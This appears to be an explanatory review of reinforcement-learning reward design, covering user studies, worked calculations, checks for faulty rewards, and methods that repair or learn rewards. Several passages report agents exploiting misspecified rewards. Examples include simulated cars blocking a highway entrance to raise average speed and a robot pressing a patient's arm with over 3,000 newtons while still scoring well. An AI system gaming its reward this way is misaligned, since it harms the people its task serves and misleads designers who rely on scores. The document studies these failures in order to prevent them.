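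The 30 participants came from four US universities. More than half were PhD students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. They had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four rewards. The instructions defined success exactly, and the software plotted it for every agent the participants trained. On average, they tried 4.1 different reward functions before submitting one.

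The reward function had to work wherever the food and water were. Of the 30 submissions, 25 led to the right behavior when the two were on adjacent corners of the grid, but only 14 (47%) did when they were as far apart as possible. That longest distance was 16 steps for the first 12 participants, who had a larger grid, and four of them succeeded. It was nine steps for the other 18, and ten succeeded.

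Participants could easily have missed the problem, because the software placed the food and water in random corners each time they trained an agent. Eight of the 12 possible placements use adjacent corners, and four use opposite corners, which is the harder layout. Someone who trained only one agent with their final reward function had a two in three chance of never seeing how that function worked on the harder layout.

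### One reward function, worked by hand

The participant whose agent drank forever, labeled P25 in the study, chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 a step. Walking to the food also earns 0.3 a step as long as thirst doesn't return, so the walk there costs nothing. Once the agent arrives, it can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 1 a step instead of 0.3:

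gain ≈ 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7

It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, earning −1 a step instead of 0.3:

loss ≈ 9 × (0.3 + 1) = 11.7

Even a successful trip therefore leaves the agent about 4.7 worse off than if it had stayed at the water. Most trips also fail, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Otherwise, the agent has to turn back without eating. Averaged over all trips, setting out leaves it about 5.3 worse off.

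This approximation ignores discounting. Discounting would reduce the loss slightly more than the gain because the walk back comes after the meal, but a discount factor of 0.99 wouldn't change the conclusion.

If the food is only three steps away, the agent loses 3.9 on the walk back and the trip is worthwhile. So whether the same four numbers work depends on the layout. The next table applies the calculation, including failed trips, to four reward functions. A positive number means the agent does better by going for food, and a negative number means it does better by staying at the water. The reward functions use different scales, so only the signs can be compared between rows.

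| Rewards for both, hungry only, thirsty only, neither | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| P25: −1, 0.3, −0.35, 1 | 1.6 | −5.3 |
| P23: −0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| Sparse: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Invented: −1, −0.9, −0.95, 1 | 13.6 | 6.7 |

The second row belongs to another participant, P23. The estimate agrees with the exact calculation by Booth and colleagues, who found that P23's reward function worked with food and water on adjacent corners but not on opposite ones. The sparse reward, which counts steps without hunger, works at both distances because it adds no penalty for being thirsty on the walk back.

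### Ranking states instead of adding rewards

P25 explained aloud that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got the maximum reward of 1, and being both was worst, so it got −1. P25 also ranked not being thirsty above not being hungry. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned similarly, by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. Booth and colleagues consider this way of reasoning the main cause of the invalid reward functions.

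Ranking the states doesn't always produce a bad reward function, though. In the study, 25 people ranked the states and 14 wrote valid reward functions, so at least nine must have done both. The invented reward function in the table puts the four states in the same order as P25's, yet it sends the agent to the food because the gaps between its rewards are different. P25 made being hungry but not thirsty much better than being both, so each thirsty step on the way back lost a lot of reward. The invented version makes it only slightly better. A ranking doesn't specify the sizes of these gaps, and the best behavior depends on those sizes multiplied by the number of steps the agent spends in each state.

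Participants who knew that rewards add up could still write a faulty reward function. P23 pointed out that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would stay at the water collecting rewards instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function P23 submitted gives that state a reward of 0.5. P23 may have been describing a different attempt, but the submitted version has the same fault.

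These percentages come from what people said while working, and some may have thought about totals without mentioning them. The format may also have encouraged ranking, since four blanks, one for each state, look like a request to grade the states. But the format probably isn't the whole explanation, because Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without expertise were similarly shortsighted when they trained agents by giving them feedback.

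### Rewards for intermediate steps

Almost all participants (97%) used reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. P25's reward of 0.3 is an example. Quenching thirst matters in this task only because it allows the agent to eat, so P25 was rewarding a means as if it were an end. Simon and Siebert found the same confusion in the lists of objectives that a language model wrote for organizations.

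The experts had reasons to shape the reward. Shaping can speed up learning, they had only an hour, and the ten participants whose agents performed best overall would each receive an extra $10. The 97% figure therefore shows how strong the habit is under time pressure.

There is a safe way to do it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add rewards of a certain form without changing which behavior is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

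γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is, with γ = 0.99. The agent then gets 0.99 for drinking when thirsty, −1 for becoming thirsty, and −0.01 for each step it stays not thirsty. It is rewarded for quenching its thirst but can't gain reward by standing at the water. P25 couldn't have written this bonus, because it depends on the change from one state to the next, and the study allowed only one fixed number per state.

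Safe shaping doesn't always make learning easier. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. It did no better than rewarding success alone, and the hand-tuned rewards that came with the tasks did better than both. They built the potentials from those same rewards, so potentials designed for the purpose might have worked better. Still, the result helps explain why practitioners keep using hand-tuned rewards despite the risk.

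### Tuning a reward function to one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward function that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones.

They first tested it without people, by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task under different settings. They scored each function by how many steps its agents spent not hungry during training. A reward function's rank under one discount factor was almost unrelated to its rank under another. One that gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else scored several times higher with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99. Changing the discount factor can change which behavior is best, so some of this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. But the rankings were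 also almost unrelated when only the learning rate changed, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates.

The researchers then checked whether participants had overfitted by retraining agents on every reward function each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a person as having overfitted if one of their rejected reward functions did much better than their final one on at least one of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 people had overfitted. The researchers excluded another eight people who had tried only one reward function or submitted one that failed even on the easy layouts.

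P20's case shows that this can have little to do with what someone wants. The table gives two of the reward functions P20 tried and the number of steps without hunger that one algorithm, DDQN, achieved over 5,000 training runs of 200 steps each.

| | Both | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 138,092 |
| Submitted | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 1,031 |

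Divided by 100, the submitted rewards are −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, close to the rejected ones. Dividing every reward by the same positive number never changes which behavior is best, and by the calculation used for P25, going for food is best under both versions. DDQN therefore most likely learned so little because of the size of the numbers, although nobody tested that separately.

The figure of 15 out of 22 probably overstates how many people overfitted. A rejected reward function only had to beat the chosen one on one of three algorithms, and the test ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen. When the researchers compared averages across all three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 people had overfitted.

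Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Keeping the two separate also helps anyone who later uses the written reward to infer what its designer wanted, because they can ignore numbers chosen to suit a learning algorithm such as DDQN.

### Omission or wrong encoding

P25's reward function is misspecified rather than underspecified, in the terms that Rani and colleagues define. The instructions stated the goal, every state had a reward, and leaving out the reward for quenched thirst would have improved the result. The mistake could be described as an omission, since the four rewards give the agent no incentive to leave the water, but P25 hadn't forgotten to include something they wanted.

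The same kind of mistake appeared in a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues had twelve graduate students write reward functions to help a simulated robot arm open a cabinet. The students could train the robot, watch videos of it and revise their functions. With a standard algorithm, their final versions typically produced 44% of the performance of the benchmark's own reward function.

The researchers explain what was wrong with five of the twelve. Three used much the same terms as the benchmark's reward function but weighted them differently. One, for example, gave a penalty on the robot's actions a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. The other two had the wrong sign on the distance to the cabinet, so the robot got more reward for moving away from it. None of these five faults was a missing term. The other seven may have had different problems. The students were also asked to edit a reward function,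 so they may not have had to think of every term themselves.

If people only had trouble remembering what they want, a complete description should solve the problem. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this with a language model, Gemini 3. They started from existing reward functions for three simulated problems, including giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. A separate model read each function's code and described it in detail, and Gemini 3 wrote a new reward function from the description. The researchers scored the new function by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the original's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

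The score for the cars was a perfect 1.00 when the goal was only to maximize average speed, but 0.17 when the goal was to balance speed against safe distances. For insulin, the score was 0.21 when the goal put health risks first, barely more than the 0.16 that Gemini 3 reached with no description of the goal. It was 0.84 when the goal was to reduce the cost of treatment and the risk of death. Each score is an average of only three attempts.

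When concerns compete, the writer must therefore name them all and also decide how much of one to give up for more of another. Some of the failure may still lie in the descriptions, since people rarely specify in ordinary prose exactly how much speed a given gain in safety is worth.

One remedy is to ask about trade-offs directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a model the same description, had it choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and fitted the weights to its choices. The score for the first insulin goal rose from 0.21 to 0.84, but the score for balancing speed and safety rose only to 0.20. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a similar process in which people without expertise turn objectives into measurable outcomes and then set the weights through comparisons.

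### Novices with every fact on display

Rani and colleagues compared two ways for ordinary people to tell a robot what to do. In one, people set a goal by choosing facts that should be true at the end, such as a suitcase being in a certain place. In the other, they wrote a reward function by filling in a grid with points for taking an action while a fact was true. For example, the robot might earn 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

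In the main study, 15 people recruited online watched videos of three tasks: moving a suitcase, stacking blocks and driving a passenger in a battery-powered car. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the behavior shown. Ten of the 15 had never taken an AI course. The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right than reward functions. Goals weren't easier, so the researchers ran two variations of the study.

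| Study | People | Answers of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos showed when facts became false | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Points for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Participants wrote correct reward functions much more often than correct goals in the main study, and about as often in the other two. The 6.7-point difference in the second row comes from a single answer. How easy a format felt was a poor guide to whether people had used it correctly. In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to specify, and writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward function.

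They also added too much far more often than too little. Of the 21 correct reward functions in the main study, 16 contained more than they needed and four allowed other behavior as well. In the two follow-up studies, every correct answer contained more than it needed. This standard is strict because a single unnecessary number counts as too much, even if it changes nothing.

The incorrect goals are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. The table of main results labels every incorrect answer "gave subset", which would mean that people left facts out. But according to the text, 75% added wrong facts and only "0.027%" left some out. That percentage is impossible with 37 incorrect goals. It probably means one answer, or 2.7%, since one divided by 37 is 0.027.

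The text is more believable than the label because it describes the specific mistake of including facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. The second study also supports the text. Correct goals rose from 17.8% to 73.3% when the videos showed which facts became false, which would mainly help people who had included too much.

### What the display implies about memory

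The novices in the study by Rani and colleagues rarely left things out, while the business students who listed their own objectives from memory missed about half. Memory could explain the difference, because the novices didn't have to think of the facts themselves. This fits the idea that people often leave out a requirement because it never comes to mind.

It isn't proof, because nobody wrote a goal or reward function without the list. The list may also have caused the additions, since people who see seven facts may assume they should use most of them. And the video showed participants exactly what to aim for, whereas the business students had to work out what they wanted. A better test would show all participants the same videos but give only half of them the list.

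The study is stronger evidence that memory isn't the only problem. More than half of the reward functions in the main study were wrong, even though the goal was on the screen and every fact was listed. Just over half of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study also failed, and they too had a stated goal and a complete set of states. The novices' tasks had no randomness and no way for the robot to get stuck in a loop, so novices couldn't have made P25's mistake, and the similar failure rates don't mean that they are as good as experts.

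Reading a reward function seems easier than writing one. Rani and colleagues gave 15 other people a correct reward function and three videos, and they picked the behavior it would produce 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A designer might therefore catch a mistake by describing a few possible runs and asking a colleague which one would score highest, though the wrong videos may have been easier to rule out than a run that exploits a real loophole.

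### What model-written rewards leave out

Language models now write many reward functions. A model proposes several, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the resulting functions typically far surpass those people write. The model can also run many more rounds of trial and error than a person could.

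But this search needs a measure of success, and someone has to decide what that measure includes. In the same paper, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated how natural the behavior looked. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, they gave a zero in 70 of 73 ratings. Nine of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and all nine moved unnaturally. Simple scripts that made the robot hop facing backward or rock in place could earn about as much.

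A strange gait may not matter for some purposes, but another result is more serious. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's main measure even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences.

Prompts contain omissions like these. The task descriptions said what the robot should achieve but little about how. With only two raters, both co-authors, the study can't show how common such behavior is. The raters agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed the task. A better search wouldn't solve the problem, because it would only find more ways to score well on a measure that leaves out the patient's comfort.

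### Adding a forgotten wish

A designer who remembers something the reward function left out still has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the designer of the cup robot sets a reward of 1 for delivering the cup, with a discount factor of 0.9, then remembers that the robot shouldn't bump into furniture. The direct route delivers the cup on the third step but bumps a table on the second. A detour avoids the table but takes five more steps. The designer adds a penalty of 0.3 for each bump, which seems large compared with the reward of 1.

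| Penalty for a bump | Return, direct route | Return, detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 − 0.27 = 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36 | 0.48 |

With a penalty of 0.3, the robot still hits the table. The detour gives a higher return only if the penalty is above about 0.37, and a longer detour would need a larger penalty. The designer can check this before training with a few lines of arithmetic, comparing the return of a run they want with that of a run they don't. This comparison won't reveal requirements they forgot to include, such as keeping the cup upright.

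## Checking and repairing a reward function

A designer who forgot to say that the cup should stay upright can reread the reward function many times without noticing the omission. Checks that have the designer compare specific runs are more effective. Some need only arithmetic, and they have exposed serious faults in published reward functions. Rankings of example runs have helped practitioners choose between reward functions. Methods for correcting an existing reward function look promising, but most of the evidence comes from simulated people. Designers still need these checks and corrections when a language model writes the reward function, because someone has to decide what counts as success.

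### Before training: eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* presents eight checks and applies them to 19 published papers on self-driving cars. It covers ten of those papers in detail, and their authors were asked for missing information. The paper uses "attribute" to mean an outcome that a reward function measures, such as collisions.

| Check | What to ask | Result for the driving papers |
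|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does it reward a way of driving rather than an outcome? | At least 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | Does a run that everyone considers worse get a higher return? | Yes for 7 of 9 |
| Accepted risk | How likely can a disaster be before doing nothing gets a higher return? | Too likely for all 9 |
| Loopholes | Does a trained agent earn reward by behaving badly? | One mild case |
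| Missing attributes | Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same outcome twice? | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust it to help an agent learn? | Yes for all 8 teams that answered |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | Yes for 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the top four checks has a fault, and one that fails any of the others may have one. Only the loophole check needs a trained agent.

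Checking for missing attributes is the most direct test for omissions. If a reward function measures progress but not comfort, it won't discourage the agent from braking hard. The researchers list eight attributes that a driving reward might need: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. One of the reward functions they studied, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 for each time step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. It covers only progress, time and collisions, which may be enough for a short experiment but not for a car that carries people.

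As with listing objectives, the designer has to think of what is missing, so a list that someone else has made can help.

A designer who adds the missing attribute still has to decide how to measure it. Suppose the designer measures progress as the share of the route the car completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather use the taxi that cancels, since it never leaves them stranded.

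The designer must also weigh the attributes against each other. The researchers suggest expressing them all in dollars so that they can be added directly. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. The designer would still have to set other prices, such as the price of frightening a passenger.

### How much crash risk a reward function accepts

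To check the preference order, the researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half of its route and then crashes. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions the researchers could calculate gave a higher return to the car that crashes.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each meter of progress, adds a little for gaining speed, and subtracts 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane completely. For a route of one kilometer:

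parked = 0

crash = 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

The damage penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger to make staying parked the better choice. The designers had penalized collisions, but the penalty was so small that it had almost no effect.

The other two reward functions gave the crash a lower return, so the researchers calculated how often a car could crash before staying still became better. The reward function for crossing an intersection is one of these. They assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 time steps, and that a car that doesn't move waits for the full 20 seconds, or 100 steps:

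success = 1 − 0.20 = 0.8

staying still = −1

crash halfway = −10 − 0.10 = −10.1

Compared with staying still, a successful crossing gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1. Driving therefore has the higher expected return if the car completes more than 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5.1, crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 0.02 km long, and the crash happens halfway through another one:

(5.1 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per crash

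Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 120 meters scores higher than one that never moves. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car needs to travel only 1.02 km between crashes to outscore one that never moves. The researchers roughly estimate that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 times that distance between crashes.

These figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes don't injure anyone. The researchers also ignored discounting, but a discount factor of 0.99 would raise the intersection figure only to about 0.14 km. These caveats don't come close to explaining a 2,000-fold gap.

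The collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 for the intersection reward to require 2,000 km between crashes. With a penalty that large, an agent might never learn to drive, because beginners crash often and it would do better by not moving. The researchers suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final penalty would still reflect how bad a crash is.

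These calculations also require the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten papers fully described all of these and the reward function. In the intersection paper, the time limit changes the result. It was 60 seconds instead of 20 for crossings with a blocked view, which raises the total penalty for staying still from 1 to 3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, driving then scores higher than staying still under the same three rewards, even with a crash every 50 meters.

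### Choosing between candidate reward functions

A designer often has several versions of a reward function and needs to know which is closest to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs from best to worst. A program ranks the same runs by their return, then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

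score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the returns are 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The person also ranks a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

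| Rank | By return | By the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe drive (10) | Safe drive |
| 2 | Gamble (4) | Parked |
| 3 | Parked (0) | Gamble |
| 4 | Crash (−50) | Crash |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings disagree only about the order of the gamble and staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

Changing the return for a crash to −100 lowers the gamble's return to −1, and the score rises to 1. But a gamble with a 5% chance of crashing would still have a return of 4.5, well above the return for staying parked. So a perfect score applies only to the runs the person ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing different kinds of runs. In the Hungry Thirsty task, scores based on 12 runs closely matched scores based on 1,200.

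Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the score, and neither does safe shaping if all runs begin the same way. The score is therefore useful for checking what a reward function encourages, but it can't show whether an algorithm will learn from that function. P20's rejected and submitted rewards in Booth and colleagues' study, for example, would probably score about the same, although one algorithm learned far less from the submitted ones.

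Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, again using the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants watched 12 runs in the order that an expert had supposedly ranked them, then chose between pairs of reward functions. Each person made these choices with the reward functions alone, with the score added, and with both the score and a chart of the two rankings.

| Information | Better reward function chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
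|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the score and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

With only the reward functions, more than half of the participants did no better than chance, though three made no mistakes. Participants also took about half as long with the score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured times didn't include ranking the runs.

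However, the expert was imaginary. The researchers ranked the runs by the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, and later used the same metric to decide which reward function was better. Participants who picked the higher score were therefore relying on nearly the same information that determined the correct answer. The study shows that the score makes a correct ranking easier to use, but not that real experts will supply one.

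### Tuning eight weights with the score

Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than designing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and could check whether their weights gave a higher return to the clip the researcher preferred. Six of them also saw the overall score after every change.

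Agents trained on the reward functions of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was only just statistically significant. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 points, which is consistent with one participant's agents nearly always succeeding and the other four's nearly always failing. If one more participant in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been about half as large. Participants who saw the score found the work easier, but still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with about 50 for the others.

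Because tuning took so much work, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the weights from the expert's comparisons. The program did about as well as the participants who saw the score, with 70% of landings on the pad. The simulator's own reward function reached 100%.

The program and the participants could weight only the eight features they were given. The researchers assumed that those features covered everything that mattered. If a reward function doesn't measure fuel use, no choice of weights will make the agent save fuel. A score that stays low after many adjustments may therefore mean that a feature is missing.

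A learned weight can also reproduce a poor description of what someone wants. The researchers wanted an aggressive driver in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, so they preferred runs with more collisions, more time off the track and more attempts to overtake. But someone who wants bold overtaking probably doesn't want crashes for their own sake. Given these preferences, the program almost removed the penalty for collisions. Its agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents trained with the game's usual reward function, but didn't finish in significantly better positions.

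### After training: finding the cause of bad behavior

After training an agent, the designer can look for behavior that nobody wanted. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends comparing the return of the bad run with the return of the same run with the bad part changed. If the bad run has the higher return, the reward function has a loophole; otherwise, the agent may have learned poorly. In the clearest example of a loophole among the driving papers, which was mild, a racing car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line because its reward function favored the middle.

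Designers can also change their minds about what they want while watching runs, as people in Shankar and colleagues' study did while grading outputs. The driving researchers consider this a good reason to edit the reward function itself, but they don't think wanting to help an algorithm learn is one.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward function can work well in every setting the designer tried and fail in a new one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes to lava. Alice did not penalize lava, so a robot that only maximizes the written reward drives through it.

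Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind:

P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the robot would do in the training setting, judged by the intended reward, if it followed the written one. β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 0, the written reward reveals nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

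P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended)

P(intended) is how likely that intention seemed before Alice wrote anything.

Suppose the training setting has one dirt route and one grass route, and Alice can write a reward that sends the robot along either. Let β be 2. If she dislikes grass, so that the grass route is worth 1 less to her than the dirt route, the chance that she writes the dirt version is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If she likes grass, so that the grass route is worth 1 more, the chance is 12%. If both attitudes seemed equally likely at first and she writes the dirt version, there is now an 88% chance that she dislikes grass.

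The same calculation doesn't change the odds that Alice minds lava, so if they were even before, the robot is still unsure. Neither training route crosses any lava, so V is the same whether she minds it or not, and she would have written the same reward in both cases. The robot then plans cautiously, avoiding places where the intended reward is very uncertain, and goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method on a small simulated grid, where it did much better than a robot that followed the written reward literally. In some versions, the designer hadn't given the robot a way to recognize lava.

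The same caution could make the robot avoid a safe, newly paved path, because the path would be just as unfamiliar as lava. The calculation also depends on the written reward having worked well in training. Some experts in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote rewards that worked in some layouts but not in others. Anyone using the method would therefore need to know which layouts each expert had considered. If they assumed that the experts had considered every layout, the method would treat many mistakes as intentional.

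### Asking about what training never tested

A robot that doesn't know whether Alice minds lava could ask her. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose such questions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight.

Alice begins by giving each dollar of the price a weight of −1. The program picks a $6 flight with a layover, although she would prefer a direct flight for $7. She adds a weight of −5 for each stop, the program picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. The program never wrongly picked an overnight flight during training, so nothing reminded her to add a weight for them. The next time, it buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

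The program asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. To her, the $6 flight is as bad as one costing $9, so she chooses the reward function that picks the $8 flight. Neither flight is the one she wants most, but her choice shows how much she minds flying overnight. Asking her to write another reward function for the same flights wouldn't help, because the $7 flight would still be best.

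The program selects the question whose answer should reveal the most about the intended reward. In simulations, as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better choices than ordinary inverse reward design. But a program answered the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can compare reward functions this easily.

The method also depends on a list of features written beforehand. Its questions can cover overnight flights only if the data show which flights are overnight. It helps a designer who forgot to weight a listed feature, but not one who needs something nobody recorded, such as wheelchair access at the gate.

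### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Another approach keeps the written reward and learns what to add to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define

repaired reward = written reward + correction

The correction starts at zero. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
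2. Show a person its runs beside runs from a reference agent, which may be an older system or one that copies a few human examples.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction so that the preferred runs tend to get higher returns.

The method leaves the reward unchanged where it already matches the person's judgment. Where the two differ, the method favors lowering the reward for the bad run over raising it for the good one. This suits the common case in which a designer has accidentally rewarded bad behavior too much. Both tendencies weaken over time, so the method can still fix other mistakes.

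The cup robot shows how this could restore a forgotten requirement. One run delivers the cup upright and another spills it, but both have a return of 0.81. The method assumes that

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

If two runs have equal returns, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. If people nearly always prefer the run with the upright cup, the method lowers the reward for tilting it. Once the spilled run's return is 3 lower than the upright run's, the formula gives a 95% chance that a person prefers the upright run. The designer doesn't have to write "keep the cup upright", but the state must include the cup's angle, and someone must compare a spilled run with an upright one.

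Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on four simulated problems with faulty rewards. In one, the reward for managing a pandemic left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the agent kept strict rules even when few people were infected. In another, the reward for controlling a group of self-driving cars was the average speed of traffic, so the cars blocked a highway entrance to stop slower vehicles from joining.

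After two rounds of correction, the method outperformed every alternative on three of the four problems and tied with the best one on the fourth, traffic. One alternative learned a reward entirely from comparisons, so the result suggests that even a faulty written reward is worth keeping. The repaired agents also outperformed the reference agents on all four problems.

A program, rather than people, made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors, so it always took political cost into account. A real person might judge a pandemic plan by infections alone and approve the run that the method was supposed to correct. The runs were also long, with 5,760 steps in the insulin task, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not judge whole runs the way their theory assumes. In that task, training the agent for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse,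 so a repaired reward still needs checking.

### Whether models that write rewards remove the problem

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for methods in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. The researchers implemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote every reward function. With most methods, it wrote eight in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 agents.

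A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to rank. Only four of the 30 changes tested on the search clearly helped. Two new methods that combined a few simple changes outranked all six. Searching for rewards that score well is therefore getting easier.

An agent can score well on a benchmark and still behave badly. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated how fully each agent completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. The robot that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kN while scratching an itch and the humanoid that hopped backward both scored well.

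The researchers scripted the backward hop to check whether the benchmark's reward was flawed or training had just produced something odd. Comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car is the same kind of test. It needs no training, so a designer could use it before starting a search.

The ratings are only a rough guide, since both raters were authors who knew the study's purpose and few clips had ratings from both. But the raters couldn't see which method had produced each clip.

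Having another model judge the behavior doesn't solve this yet. Some methods use a model that looks at still frames from each run. On the highest-scoring runs, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of those differences may come from errors in the benchmark's scores, but still frames don't show how hard a robot is pressing. The model also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the result, a problem the researchers found only when people looked at the clips.

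Simple automatic checks may no longer catch much. In one set of experiments, a program tested whether each new reward function gave an expert's run a higher return than a random run, and it rejected none of about 600. A capable model rarely writes a reward function that fails this test, so a useful check has to compare two runs that both complete the task, one of them in an unacceptable way. For the robot that scratches an itch, that means comparing a gentle scratch with a painful one. If both get the same return, the reward function doesn't measure force. A designer who hasn't thought of force won't make that comparison, but someone reviewing the trained robot could still notice the problem if the force readings appear beside the video.
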